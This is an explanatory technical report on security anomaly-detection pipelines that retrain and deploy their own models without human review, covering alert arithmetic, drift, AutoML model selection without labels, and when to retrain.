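# Anomaly detection pipelines that retrain and deploy their own models without human review

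## What the pipeline does and which decisions it takes from people

Anomaly detection software finds attacks on a computer network by learning what ordinary activity looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. The model that does the flagging, called the anomaly detector, goes out of date as the network changes, so someone has to retrain it, test the new version and deploy it. In some security monitoring systems, a program called a self-governing pipeline does all of this. It picks the type of model, trains it on recent data, tests it and deploys it by rules that people wrote beforehand, and no person approves each new model.

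### From event to alert

Most monitoring products combine anomaly detection with a simpler method, signature matching. A signature is a pattern that belongs to a known threat. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published in 2007 by NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe". If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", the signature no longer matches and the malware gets through.

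An anomaly detector monitors the network for a training period, typically days and sometimes weeks, and builds a profile of normal behaviour. The profile might show, for example, that web traffic takes up 13% of bandwidth at the internet border during working hours. The detector then raises an alert when activity falls far outside the profile, so it can detect new attacks without a list of known threats. But harmless activity can be unusual too. NIST describes a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, the detector will probably flag it when it does.

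Between the event and the alert stand a score and a threshold. Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, set out the arithmetic for an early detector that the research institute SRI International developed for the US Navy. NIDES kept a profile for each user, covering such things as the files the user opened and the processor time the user consumed. For each of these measures it computed a number S, close to zero when recent behaviour was common in the profile and larger as it became rarer (1.96 marks the rarest 5%). The overall score was the average of the squares:

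T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²) / n

Four measures at 0.5 give a score of 0.25. If one of them jumps to 4, the score rises to about 4.2, so a single very odd measure outweighs several slightly odd ones.

The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alert. Javitz and Valdes calculated theirs from past scores, so that each alert level came with a false positive rate. They left the security officer to decide which levels to act on, based partly on how many false leads he or she had time to pursue.

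### Ten million events and a hundred attacks

Take a network that produces 10 million events a day (logins, connections, file accesses), of which 100 are malicious. Its detector has a recall of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the attacks, and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. Both figures sound very good. In a day the detector catches 99 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless events, which comes to about 10,000. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is then

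99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

About one in a hundred alerts comes from an attack. Reading every alert, at five minutes each, would take analysts about 840 hours a day.

Harmless events outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through a smaller case with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be real. Cutting recall to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect recall, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would react to them.

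On the larger network, too, reducing false positives would improve the alerts more than raising recall would. Raising recall from 99% to 100% would add one true alert a day. For half of the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

These numbers are stylised, and Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and wanted measurements to replace them. A raw count of flagged events also overstates how much people have to read, because software can suppress repeats. NIDES, for example, notified the officer only when a user's alert level changed. But 1% is far below a tolerable precision, and suppressing repeats does not remove thousands of unrelated false alarms.

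Balanced accuracy, another measure, averages the share of attacks and the share of harmless events that the detector classifies correctly. Here it is (99% + 99.9%) / 2 = 99.45%. If a retrained version doubles the false positive rate to 0.2% and recall stays the same, balanced accuracy falls only to 99.40%, a change few people would notice in a report, but the analysts' false alerts rise from 10,000 to 20,000 a day. Software that judges new models by balanced accuracy alone will score the two versions almost the same.

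### Why a frozen detector decays

Drift is change over time in the events a detector monitors or in what those events mean. In data drift, the events change. For example, when the company moves its file storage to a cloud service, harmless traffic no longer matches the profile. If that triples the false positive rate, the example network gets 30,000 false alerts a day, even though nobody has changed the detector. In concept drift, the meaning of an event changes. If attackers start using a remote administration tool that only the IT department used to run, an event that used to be harmless may now be part of an attack.

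NIST distinguishes static profiles, which stay the same until someone orders a new one, from dynamic profiles, which adjust constantly. Dynamic profiles avoid the inaccuracy that static profiles eventually develop, but an attacker who increases malicious activity slowly enough may get the detector to treat it as normal.

Drift also undermines a model's initial approval. Diethe, Borchert and colleagues (2019) point out in *Continual Learning in Practice* that models are usually tested once, at deployment, like any other software. Once the data changes, the test results no longer apply, and the model may not behave as it did when it was approved, even if nobody has altered it. This is probably the best reason to automate updates, whatever one thinks of removing the reviewer.

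### Once round the loop

AutoML (automated machine learning) is software that searches over data preparation, model types and settings in place of an engineer. The search ends when it has produced a model. A self-governing pipeline puts the search inside a loop that keeps running after the model is deployed. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to operating machine learning that the company last reviewed in August 2024, describes most of the parts of such a pipeline, and they apply to the example network with little change.

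The pipeline collects recent events and checks them before training. An AutoML search then chooses the type of model, unless an engineer has fixed it in advance. While the resulting detector is in service, the pipeline checks for drift by comparing incoming data with the detector's training data. A change in the data's statistics is a reason to retrain. If the format is wrong, with missing fields or unexpected values, Google Cloud advises stopping the pipeline so that people can investigate. The distinction matters on a network because a broken sensor and a real change in traffic can both make the data look unfamiliar.

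A retraining trigger, which may be a schedule, a drift alarm or a fall in measured performance, starts the next training run. The run produces a new model, the challenger, which might replace the model now in service, the incumbent. The pipeline tests both, and an automatic pass-or-fail rule, the promotion gate, determines whether the challenger takes over. Google Cloud recommends checking segments of the data as well as the total, since a challenger can be better overall but worse on one part of the network. A challenger that passes goes into service, often on a small share of traffic first (a canary release). Monitoring continues, and its results can trigger the next run. The pipeline also keeps a pointer to the previous model so that it can return to an earlier version known to work (a rollback).

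The comparison is the least reliable step when the pipeline is meant to detect attacks. Measuring a model's recall requires labelled attacks, but on the example network only one event in 100,000 is an attack, and nobody labels them. Javitz and Valdes had the same problem in 1994. They lacked real intrusions, so they simulated a stranger using an account by running one user's ordinary records through another user's profile, and counted how often NIDES flagged them as anomalous. This test measures how well a detector tells users apart, and Javitz and Valdes doubted that an intruder's behaviour would resemble another user's normal behaviour.

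### Where the approval disappears

Degrees of automation are easiest to tell apart by who makes each decision. Google Cloud describes three levels. At level 0, people carry out every step by hand and release a new model perhaps a couple of times a year. At level 1, they deploy a training pipeline instead of a model, and the pipeline trains and serves models itself whenever a trigger fires. Level 2 also automates building and testing the pipeline's own code. The table compares levels 0 and 1 with two other arrangements that matter for detectors.

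| Arrangement | Who picks the type of model | What starts retraining | Who or what puts the new model into service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work (Google Cloud's level 0) | An engineer | An engineer | An engineer |
| Automatic retraining with sign-off | An engineer | A trigger | A person who has seen the test results |
| Continuous training (Google Cloud's level 1) | An engineer | A trigger | A promotion gate |
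| Full self-governing pipeline | An AutoML search | A trigger | A promotion gate |

Continuous training can use the same training code as automatic retraining with sign-off, but it removes individual approval. When a challenger model gets good test results, the pipeline deploys it without waiting for someone who can refuse it.

People still choose the measure that the promotion gate uses, set the pass mark and write the code. Even at level 2, Google Cloud has people move new pipeline code into production by hand after several successful trial runs, and it leaves the analysis of data and models to data scientists. People approve the procedure, which then promotes models, possibly hundreds of them, based on data that none of the approvers has seen. An organisation may have good reasons for this, most obviously speed.

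In *AutonoML*, Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2024) make a related distinction between automation and autonomy. They define automation as finding and deploying a good model with minimal human interaction, and autonomy as the ability to adjust that model independently as circumstances change over its lifetime. By that standard, a company that runs AutoML once and freezes the resulting model has automated its data scientists' work without giving the system any autonomy.

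### Changing the model and acting on an alert

Security vendors also use "autonomous" to describe software that acts on alerts. Such software has existed since at least 2007, when NIST described intrusion prevention systems that could cut a network connection, block a user account or reconfigure a firewall when they detected a threat.

Recent products also use AI agents to investigate alerts. In August 2026, the security company SentinelOne described agents that investigate alerts, reach a verdict and carry out a response, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*. Customers decide beforehand where the agents may act alone and where they need human approval. The company says the agents handle more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. This autonomy covers what happens after an alert, not how the detector that raised it was put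 into service.

Autonomy over the model and autonomy over the response to alerts vary independently. A detector that nobody has retrained for three years can be set up to disconnect machines automatically, and one that replaces itself every night may only send alerts to an analyst. This report is about autonomy over the model, but the combination deserves some worry. On the example network, 10,000 false alerts would take up an analyst's time, whereas an automatic response to each would interrupt 10,000 pieces of legitimate activity. If the pipeline also promotes its own models, a bad update can go from training to blocking users without anyone intervening.

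### Where the idea came from

Detectors have been updating without a person for at least three decades. NIDES revised its profiles every night, and its designers recommended halving the weight of old behaviour every 30 days. Javitz and Valdes made updating "without Human Intervention" an explicit test of any statistical method for intrusion detection. They reasoned that a system with 2,000 user profiles and 14 quiet hours a day has 25 seconds to update each profile, and that no trained statistician will be available at midnight. They ruled out cluster analysis, which groups similar events together, partly because it needed an expert's attention to give decent results. However, the nightly job only updated the numbers in each profile, and NIDES did not change its method or choose between rival models.

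Anomaly detection spread slowly. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that machine learning for intrusion detection was widely researched but rarely used on real networks. Their reasons included the serious consequences of errors and the lack of training data, both of which the arithmetic above shows. Standards bodies were also slow to update their guidance. NIST published a draft revision of its 2007 intrusion detection guide in 2012, never finalised it and has since retired it.

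The machinery for continuous retraining came mostly from outside anomaly detection. Facebook described its internal platform FBLearner Flow in 2016, and Uber described Michelangelo in 2017. Diethe and colleagues at Amazon saw both as built to get models into production more smoothly. They wanted to automate what comes afterwards, so that deployed models would need no manual maintenance, and called this goal "zero touch" machine learning. Their "auto-adaptive" design has one component that watches the incoming data, another that watches the predictions, and a policy engine that picks an action, such as retraining, keeping the current model or rolling back. The policy engine can be as simple as a short set of rules, but the more ambitious version learns its policy by trial and error, and the designers acknowledged that it would make some poor decisions while learning. The paper reports no trial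 of the architecture, so it shows what engineers wanted to build in 2019 but not how well it works.

Telecommunications engineers use similar language. In 2017 the European standards body ETSI set up a group on "zero-touch" management for networks too complex to configure by hand. *Zero-Touch Networks* (El Rajab, Yang and Shami, 2023) surveys the field and proposes using AutoML, including automatic model updating, to run its machine learning. Despite the name, a zero-touch network as the paper describes it still needs a human operator to validate and accept the changes it suggests after analysing its own state. The paper's AutoML case study predicted application throughput, whose true value is available soon after the prediction, which is not the case for attacks.

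It is hard to establish how many security teams let detectors replace themselves in 2026, and neither of the two sources cited here supports an estimate. Google Cloud describes the fully manual process as the most common level of machine-learning practice, but its description dates from 2024, covers all industries together and gives no percentage. SentinelOne says that more than a third of its eligible customers run its investigating agents, but that figure measures the use of automated investigation and doesn't show who approves new models.

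## How the pipeline chooses a detector

To build a detector, the pipeline needs an algorithm, such as a collection of decision trees, and settings for it, such as how many trees to grow. Settings that have to be in place before training starts are called hyperparameters. AutoML software searches for the algorithm and its hyperparameters together, since settings that suit one algorithm mean nothing to another. Yang and Shami (2025), in *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity*, write the problem as

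(A\*, λ\*) = argmin over A, λ of (1/K) × Σᵢ L(A, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ), for i = 1 to K.

Here A is an algorithm, λ is its hyperparameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model makes more or worse mistakes. Each candidate is a pair of A and λ. The software splits the labelled data into K parts. In round i, it trains the candidate on Tᵢ (all the parts but one) and computes the loss on Vᵢ (the part left out). The candidate's validation loss is the average over the K rounds, and the search returns the pair with the lowest validation loss.

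The choice of loss matters a great deal. On the example network, a model that never raises an alert classifies 99.999% of events correctly, so a search that minimises the plain error rate could settle on it. A common alternative is to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × true alerts / (2 × true alerts + false alerts + missed attacks).

The example network's detector has an F1 of about 2%. If its false positive rate doubles, F1 falls to about 1%, but balanced accuracy hardly changes. Even F1 scores are noisy when attacks are this rare. Even if analysts could label a whole day of events and the software split them into five parts, each part would hold about 20 attacks, so one missed attack would lower recall on that part by five percentage points. With several hundred candidates, the highest score may be due to chance.

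### A search with labels, step by step

Yang and Shami built an intrusion detection system around this search. It is strictly a classifier rather than an anomaly detector, because it learns from labelled examples to sort traffic into normal activity and named types of attack. It therefore has no category for a new type of attack. Their paper is useful here because it gives results with and without the individual steps.

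The pipeline first prepares the data. It tests whether the values of each feature (a measured property of the traffic) follow a bell curve, and uses the result to choose between two ways of putting features on a common scale. It then adds synthetic records to any class with fewer than half the average number of records. One of its two methods, SMOTE, takes a real record X and a similar record Y from the same class and puts a new one at a random point between them:

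new record = X + r × (Y − X), with r drawn at random between 0 and 1.

The other method, ADASYN, concentrates on records that are hard to tell from other classes. In one dataset, these methods increased the number of training examples of an attack type called infiltration from 28 to 1,531, so about 98% of them were synthetic.

Next comes feature selection. The pipeline computes each feature's information gain, meaning how much the feature reduces uncertainty about the class of a record, and looks for a small set of features with a large total gain. It does this by particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions ("particles") move through the space of possibilities at once. Each particle has a position x and a velocity v, which the software updates by

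v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v.

The first term keeps the particle moving as before. The second pulls it towards p, the best position it has found so far, and the third towards g, the best that any particle has found. The weights w, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each effect, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers. In feature selection, a position is a string of ones and zeros that marks each feature as kept or dropped.

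A second swarm then solves the search problem in the formula above. Each particle represents either XGBoost or LightGBM, both of which combine many decision trees, together with values for hyperparameters such as the number of trees, their maximum depth and the learning rate. The search aims for a high F1, high average confidence in the predictions and a short time to classify each record. Such a multi-objective search keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on all goals, and picks a compromise among them. Yang and Shami weight the three goals equally by default, but a user can change the weights.

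The evaluation used 26,800 records from CICIDS2017, a public dataset of normal and attack traffic, and 31,289 from IoTID20, which contains traffic from a smart home. A fifth of each served as the test set. The table shows the results for XGBoost, with the reported accuracy converted into the number of misclassified test records.

| Steps applied to XGBoost | Errors in 5,360 records (CICIDS2017) | Training time | Errors in 6,258 records (IoTID20) | Training time |
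|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default settings) | 15 | 5.77 s | 52 | 4.75 s |
| Data preparation | 14 | 6.58 s | 47 | 7.76 s |
| Data preparation and feature selection | 15 | 3.01 s | 47 | 2.26 s |
| Data preparation and tuning | 15 | 5.31 s | 50 | 6.04 s |
| All three | 12 | 2.82 s | 43 | 1.47 s |

On CICIDS2017, the whole pipeline raised F1 from 99.708% to 99.773%, a difference of three records. Even if the tuned model corrected three errors and made no new ones, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25, so the gain could easily be chance. The nine-record gain on IoTID20 is more convincing. The efficiency gains are clearer still. With LightGBM on CICIDS2017, the pipeline cut training time from 1.27 to 0.33 seconds and model size from 2.23 to 0.42 megabytes.

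These times appear to cover only the training of the final model on an ordinary desktop processor. Yang and Shami don't report how long the search takes, though it has to train many candidates. A swarm of 30 particles that moved 20 times, with five training runs per position, would need 3,000 runs. At one second each, the search would take 50 minutes for about 21,000 training records. Repeating it at every retraining on a network with 10 million events a day would take much longer.

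*Enabling AutoML for Zero-Touch Network Security* (Yang, El Rajab and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pipeline that tries four algorithms with default settings, then tunes the best two by particle swarm. On 28,307 records from CICIDS2017, before any automation, a simple neural network had an F1 of 58.8%, a nearest-neighbour method 92.9%, a random forest 99.2% and LightGBM 99.53%. The full pipeline chose LightGBM and raised its F1 to 99.56%. The choice of algorithm therefore made a difference of up to 40 points, while everything else added 0.03. Automated data preparation and feature selection lowered F1 for three of the four algorithms, including the neural network, which fell to 44.8%. On a second dataset, 5G-NIDD, the best F1 rose from 99.73% to 99.90%.

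For data like these, trying a few sensible algorithms with default settings gets nearly all of the benefit. Tuning might help more on harder data, since there is little left to gain here at 99.5%.

### Why benchmark scores transfer poorly

Precision depends on how common attacks are, and the benchmarks contain far too many of them. Attacks make up 32% of Yang and Shami's CICIDS2017 records and 94% of their IoTID20 records, compared with 0.001% of events on the example network. The example detector has a precision of about 1% on its own network but would have a precision of 99.8% on their CICIDS2017 test set, which is almost exactly the figure they report for their best model.

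The test sets are also too small to measure the false positive rates that matter. The CICIDS2017 test set has 3,656 harmless records, so a single false alarm amounts to a rate of 0.027%, or about 2,700 false alerts a day on the example network. A model that raises no false alarms on this test could still have a true rate of up to about 0.08% (at 95% confidence), or about 8,000 false alerts a day. Showing that a detector stays below 0.001%, the rate at which half of the alerts would be real, would take about 300,000 harmless records without a false alarm.

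Rare attacks have the opposite problem. The same test set contains eight examples of infiltration. In Yang and Shami's CICIDS2017 results, each model's recall equals its accuracy, as happens when recall is averaged across classes in proportion to their size. Infiltration therefore determines only 0.15% of the overall recall, though it may be the attack that matters most to a security team.

How the data is split can also inflate the results. Yang and Shami assigned records to the training and test sets at random. A port scan or a flood of junk requests produces many nearly identical records, and a random split puts some of them in each set, so a model can score well by memorizing its training data. Exact duplicates would make this worse. A random split also lets the model train on traffic recorded after the events it is tested on, which a deployed detector can never do. Training on earlier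 days and testing on later ones would be closer to real use, and leaving an entire attack type out of training would show how the detector handles a new kind of attack.

The search may also leak validation data into training, because the pipeline creates synthetic records before it splits the training data for validation. A synthetic record can then end up in the training part while the real records it was made from are in the validation part. This would inflate the validation scores, though the final test set contains only real records.

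Yang, El Rajab and colleagues also ran a version that processes records one at a time, with each model predicting a record's label before learning from it. The best of these models reached an F1 of 96.3% on CICIDS2017 without AutoML and 99.1% with it. This test is more realistic, and the larger gain suggests that automation may help more when a model has to keep learning. But the model receives the correct label straight after each prediction, which nobody can supply on a live network.

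Labelling errors also make such small differences hard to interpret. If one label in a thousand were wrong, about five of the 5,360 CICIDS2017 test records would be mislabelled, more than the three that separate the tuned model from the default one. A search for improvements of a tenth of a point may then favour models that reproduce the labelling errors.

Finally, much benchmark traffic is staged. 5G-NIDD comes from a test network at the University of Oulu in Finland, where attacker machines mostly ran denial-of-service attacks and port scans against a server. Yang, El Rajab and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks in 5G-NIDD and CICIDS2017 are easier to distinguish than those in more complex datasets, and that other groups' models also score above 99%. In *The Technological Emergence of AutoML*, Scriven, Kedziora and colleagues (2022) similarly conclude that, across industries, one cannot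 assume AutoML methods developed on clean, controlled data will give the best results in messy real conditions. The benchmark results show that the search software works, but they are weak evidence of how many attacks its detectors would catch on a company's network, or how many false alerts they would raise.

### What is left when nobody has labelled the data

The example network has no labels, so the pipeline cannot compute L. It can still train a hundred detectors, each of which will rank the day's events from most to least suspicious, but it cannot check which ranking puts the attacks at the top.

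Research on "unsupervised" detectors, which train without labels, often avoids this problem by using labels at a later stage. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) acknowledges that its unsupervised detectors are not truly unsupervised, because it used labels to help choose their hyperparameters. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) tried every possible alert threshold on the test data and reported the one with the best F1. This is standard practice and a fair way to compare how well detectors rank events, but a pipeline without labels cannot find that threshold, so its results would probably be worse.

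One substitute for the missing loss is reconstruction error. Some detectors learn to compress and rebuild normal data, then flag whatever they rebuild badly. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a paper on sounds inside electric vehicles, describes the practice of choosing the model that rebuilds normal validation data most accurately. The assumption is that this model will also be good at spotting anomalies. This assumption can fail, because a flexible enough model may rebuild anomalies just as accurately and flag nothing.

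In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested seven families of strategies for choosing a model without labels. They trained 297 models (eight detection algorithms with various settings) on each of 39 datasets, let each strategy pick a model, and then used the labels to evaluate its choice.

Three of the families judge each model on its own. The simplest treat a good detector as one that separates its scores cleanly into a high group and a low group. The Xie-Beni index, for example, is

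XB = (sum of squared distances from each score to its group's centre) / (n × squared distance between the two centres),

where n is the number of records and a lower value is better. Related measures reward a model whose scores for ordinary records lie close together. The obvious weakness, as Ma and colleagues note, is that a model that gives records a 0 or a 1 at random would look excellent. A more elaborate measure called IREOS also examines the records themselves. It trains a classifier for each record to see how easily that record can be separated from the rest, and favours models that give high scores to the easily separated ones.

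The other four families look for agreement between models. In ModelCentrality, a model's score is its average similarity to all the others:

MCᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ, for all j other than i,

where N is the number of models and Bᵢⱼ measures how similarly models i and j rank the records. The idea is that good models resemble one another while bad ones go wrong in different ways. This breaks down if most of the candidates have the same blind spot.

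Ma and colleagues measured performance by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Choosing a model at random gave an average of 0.342, and the stand-alone measures showed no statistically significant improvement on that. The Xie-Beni index reached 0.354 and IREOS 0.335, and IREOS took more than 16 days on the largest dataset. The cluster measures performed poorly even though the researchers gave them the true number of anomalies, which a live pipeline would not have.

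Agreement-based strategies beat random choice, with averages between 0.37 and 0.40. But none of the strategies was significantly better than an isolation forest with randomly chosen settings, which averaged 0.399. An isolation forest is a fast detector that builds randomised trees on samples of the data. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the strategies would be useful in practice, since nobody would train hundreds of models to match a single fast one.

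Better models were available, but the strategies could not find them. Other algorithms beat the isolation forest on 28 of the 39 datasets, and with random settings it performed only about as well as the 84th-best of the 297 models. The ranking might differ on network traffic, because the datasets were general collections rather than network logs and the candidates did not include deep neural networks. Still, on this evidence, an organisation without labels would do better to have an engineer choose one robust algorithm and let the pipeline retrain it than to automate the choice.

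### Borrowing labels from other data

If the new data has no labels, the pipeline may be able to choose a detector using older datasets that do. *Automating Outlier Detection via Meta-Learning* (Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu, 2020) introduced MetaOD, which recommends a detector for a new dataset much as a film service recommends films to a new customer. The past datasets correspond to existing customers, and the detectors to films.

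MetaOD starts from a table P with a row for each past dataset and a column for each model. Each cell holds the model's measured performance on that dataset, which is where the labels come in. The system approximates the table as

P ≈ U × Vᵀ,

so that a short list of numbers describes each dataset (a row of U) and another describes each model (a row of V). Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results predicts how well that model does on that dataset. For a new dataset, MetaOD computes descriptive features, such as the spread and skew of the values. It also runs four quick detectors and records properties of their output, for example the largest gap between neighbouring scores. A regression model turns these features into a row of U, and MetaOD picks the model with the highest predicted performance. It does not have to train and compare the candidates on the new data.

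Zhao and colleagues report that MetaOD's choices significantly outperformed the isolation forest, while Ma and colleagues' label-free strategies did not. However, Zhao and colleagues state that MetaOD's main condition is that the new task must resemble at least some of the tasks it learned from. A company with labelled incidents from several similar networks could meet this condition. If MetaOD had only public benchmarks to learn from, the faults in those benchmarks would affect its choices.

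*Automated Model Selection for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Ying, Duan and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft monitoring system built on a similar idea, which more than 200 of the company's product teams used to watch over 4 million series of business and service measurements. For each series, the software computes 82 features, and a classifier uses them to choose one of three simple detectors. A second model then sets that detector's main parameter, such as its alert threshold. The detectors don't need labels, but training the selector required series in which people had marked the anomalies. Its developers found which detector and setting worked best on each of these series, then trained the selector on the results.

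The developers had 1,570 such series. They trained the selector on a random three quarters of them and tested it on the rest, where it reached an F1 of 0.474, compared with 0.419 for the best single detector. The gain came entirely from fewer false alerts, as precision rose from 0.375 to 0.478 while recall stayed at about 0.47. With the best parameters for the test data, which no live system could know, F1 would have been 0.571, so setting the parameters was a large part of the difficulty. Anomalies, such as a drop in sales, made up 7.6% of the data points. A user can recognise and report a drop in sales, but few people on a network would notice a quiet intruder and correct the detector.

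More recent progress has mostly been in particular fields. For batteries, *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) tunes detectors on labelled data and applies the same settings to unlabelled data. In particle physics, *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (2025) proposes tuning detectors with ARGOS, a measure that can be computed from the data alone. Tuning on an ordinary classification loss gave worse performance, most noticeably for neural networks and a tree-based method, so a pipeline that minimises a convenient loss can choose the wrong detector.

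The general problem of choosing a detector without labels remains unsolved. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (July 2026) calls it an open problem and mentions an earlier failed attempt to solve it for machine sounds. The paper's own criterion only keeps a sound detector's alert threshold balanced between different recording conditions. For spacecraft data, *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) sets hyperparameters by standard practice and suggests AutoML only for missions that have labelled history.

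Agents built on large language models could widen the search because they can write and revise a detector's code instead of choosing from a fixed list. With good labels, they might find detectors that an engineer would not have tried. Without labels, an agent can draw on what it has learned about similar data, a looser version of MetaOD's approach, but it still cannot measure how many attacks its detector misses. Trying more candidates may even lead to a worse choice, since each one is another chance for a bad detector to score well on a flawed measure.

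## When the pipeline retrains and where its labels come from

Any detector the pipeline chooses will get worse as the data drifts, so the pipeline needs a rule for when to train a replacement. The decline can be fast. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on a year of Android apps and found that its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months of use. There are three kinds of retraining trigger, and each needs different information.

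| Retraining trigger | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A calendar | Any change until the next run |
| Change in the input data | Recent events and a reference sample, without labels | A change in what an event means |
| Fall in measured performance | Labels for recent events | Errors that nobody has labelled |

Retraining on a schedule is the simplest option and the easiest to predict. But if the company on the example network moves its file storage just after a weekly run and the false positive rate triples, analysts will get about 140,000 extra false alerts before the next run. In a quiet month, the same schedule produces four unneeded models, and each adds a risk of deploying a bad one.

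### Testing for a change in the data

To detect a change in the input, the pipeline compares recent events with a reference sample, usually the detector's training data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time, such as the number of bytes in a connection. It computes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of reference events with a value of x or less, and G(x) is the same share for recent events. If 60% of connections used to be smaller than 10 kilobytes and only 45% are now, D is at least 0.15. The test raises an alarm when D exceeds

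c × √(1/a + 1/b),

where a and b are the numbers of events in the two samples. At the 5% significance level, c is about 1.36, and the test raises a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. With 500 events in each sample, the limit is 0.086.

Testing each of a network record's many features separately produces a lot of false alarms. With 60 features tested at the 5% level, the expected number is 60 × 0.05 = 3 per round. If the features were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, so a pipeline that retrained after any alarm would retrain almost every time it checked. The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving about 0.083% per feature. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round to about 5%, but it raises the limit on D from 0.086 to 0.125, so the pipeline misses smaller changes.

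Large samples make the test oversensitive. With a million events in each sample, the limit at the 5% level is only 0.002, and Tuesday's traffic probably differs from Monday's by more than that. The test also assumes that events are independent, but network events come in bursts. It is more practical to set the limit from past data. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues take the largest D across all features and set the alarm limit at the 95th percentile of its past values. If the past traffic was typical, that gives about one false alarm in 20 quiet rounds, however many features there are.

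### Testing for a fall in performance

DDM (Drift Detection Method) monitors the detector's error rate, so it needs to know whether each prediction was right. After n labelled events with an error rate of p, it computes the standard error

s = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

DDM stores the values of p and s from the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 × s_min, and declares drift at p_min + 3 × s_min. For example, if the sum was lowest after 1,000 events, with an error rate of 5%, s_min is about 0.7%, so DDM issues a warning when p + s reaches 6.4% and declares drift at 7.1%.

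ADWIN (adaptive windowing) is the method of Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of recent values, such as a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct prediction, and tries cutting the window into an older part and a newer part at different points. It raises an alarm if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √(½ × (1/a + 1/b) × ln(4n/δ)),

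where a and b are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and δ (delta) limits the risk of a false alarm. ADWIN then drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the data is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to guess the right length in advance. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved bounds on its rates of false positives and false negatives.

With two halves of 500 observations and δ = 0.002, the logarithm is ln(2,000,000) ≈ 14.5, so

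ε = √(½ × 0.004 × 14.5) ≈ 0.17.

The error rate would have to move by about 17 percentage points before the alarm fired. The formula requires such a large change because it makes no assumption about how the values are distributed. Versions that use the variance of the values detect smaller changes when errors are rare.

On the example network, neither method would detect the most important failure, in which the detector stops flagging attacks altogether. That would add 99 mistakes a day and raise the overall error rate by only 0.001 percentage points. The pipeline could run ADWIN on attacks only, but collecting 500 of them would take five days, even if someone identified every attack. By the formula above, recall would have to fall from 99% to about 82% to set off the alarm.

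ADWIN can also monitor values that need no labels, such as the share of events that the detector flags. If the false positive rate tripled, this share would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. ADWIN would need about six million events on each side of the change to detect it, so the alarm would come after about 14 hours. An alarm would not identify the cause, because a rise in alerts could come from drift or a wave of attacks, and a fall could come from a quieter network or a detector that has stopped working.

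### Whether retraining is worth it

A drift alarm shows that something has changed, but not that a new model would do better. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues start their study from this distinction. A browser update might change the size of thousands of connections without affecting the detector's accuracy. Or the change might matter, but an hour after the file storage moves, most of the available training data still describes the old network. The change could also be an attack in progress, and retraining on recent data would then teach the detector that the attack is normal. Conversely, attackers who adopt the IT department's remote administration tool may leave the input statistics almost unchanged, so no alarm goes off even though retraining would be useful.

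Another approach is to compare costs. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining against a "staleness cost", the extra mistakes that come from keeping an old model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the costs over a planning horizon:

total cost = e × N × (α × R + sum of the error rates in each period), with α = c / (e × N).

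Here R is the number of retraining runs, c is the cost of each run, N is the number of predictions per period, and e is the cost of each wrong prediction. If α is 0.1, one run costs as much as getting a tenth of a period's predictions wrong.

Suppose that on the example network a false alert costs $5 of an analyst's time and retraining costs $5,000, including tests. Retraining recovers its cost once it prevents 1,000 false alerts. After the file storage move, a successful retraining would do that in little more than an hour, if analysts would have read all those alerts. But this calculation assigns the same cost to every mistake. If a missed attack costs $100,000, a new model that misses one more attack a day has to prevent 20,000 false alerts a day to break even.

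Regol and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how many times it makes sense to retrain:

R ≤ T − √(α / L),

where T is the number of periods and L is the most that the error rate can change when a model trains on data from one period later. If L is one percentage point and α is 1, the square root is 10. A plan that covers ten periods or fewer should then include no retraining at all.

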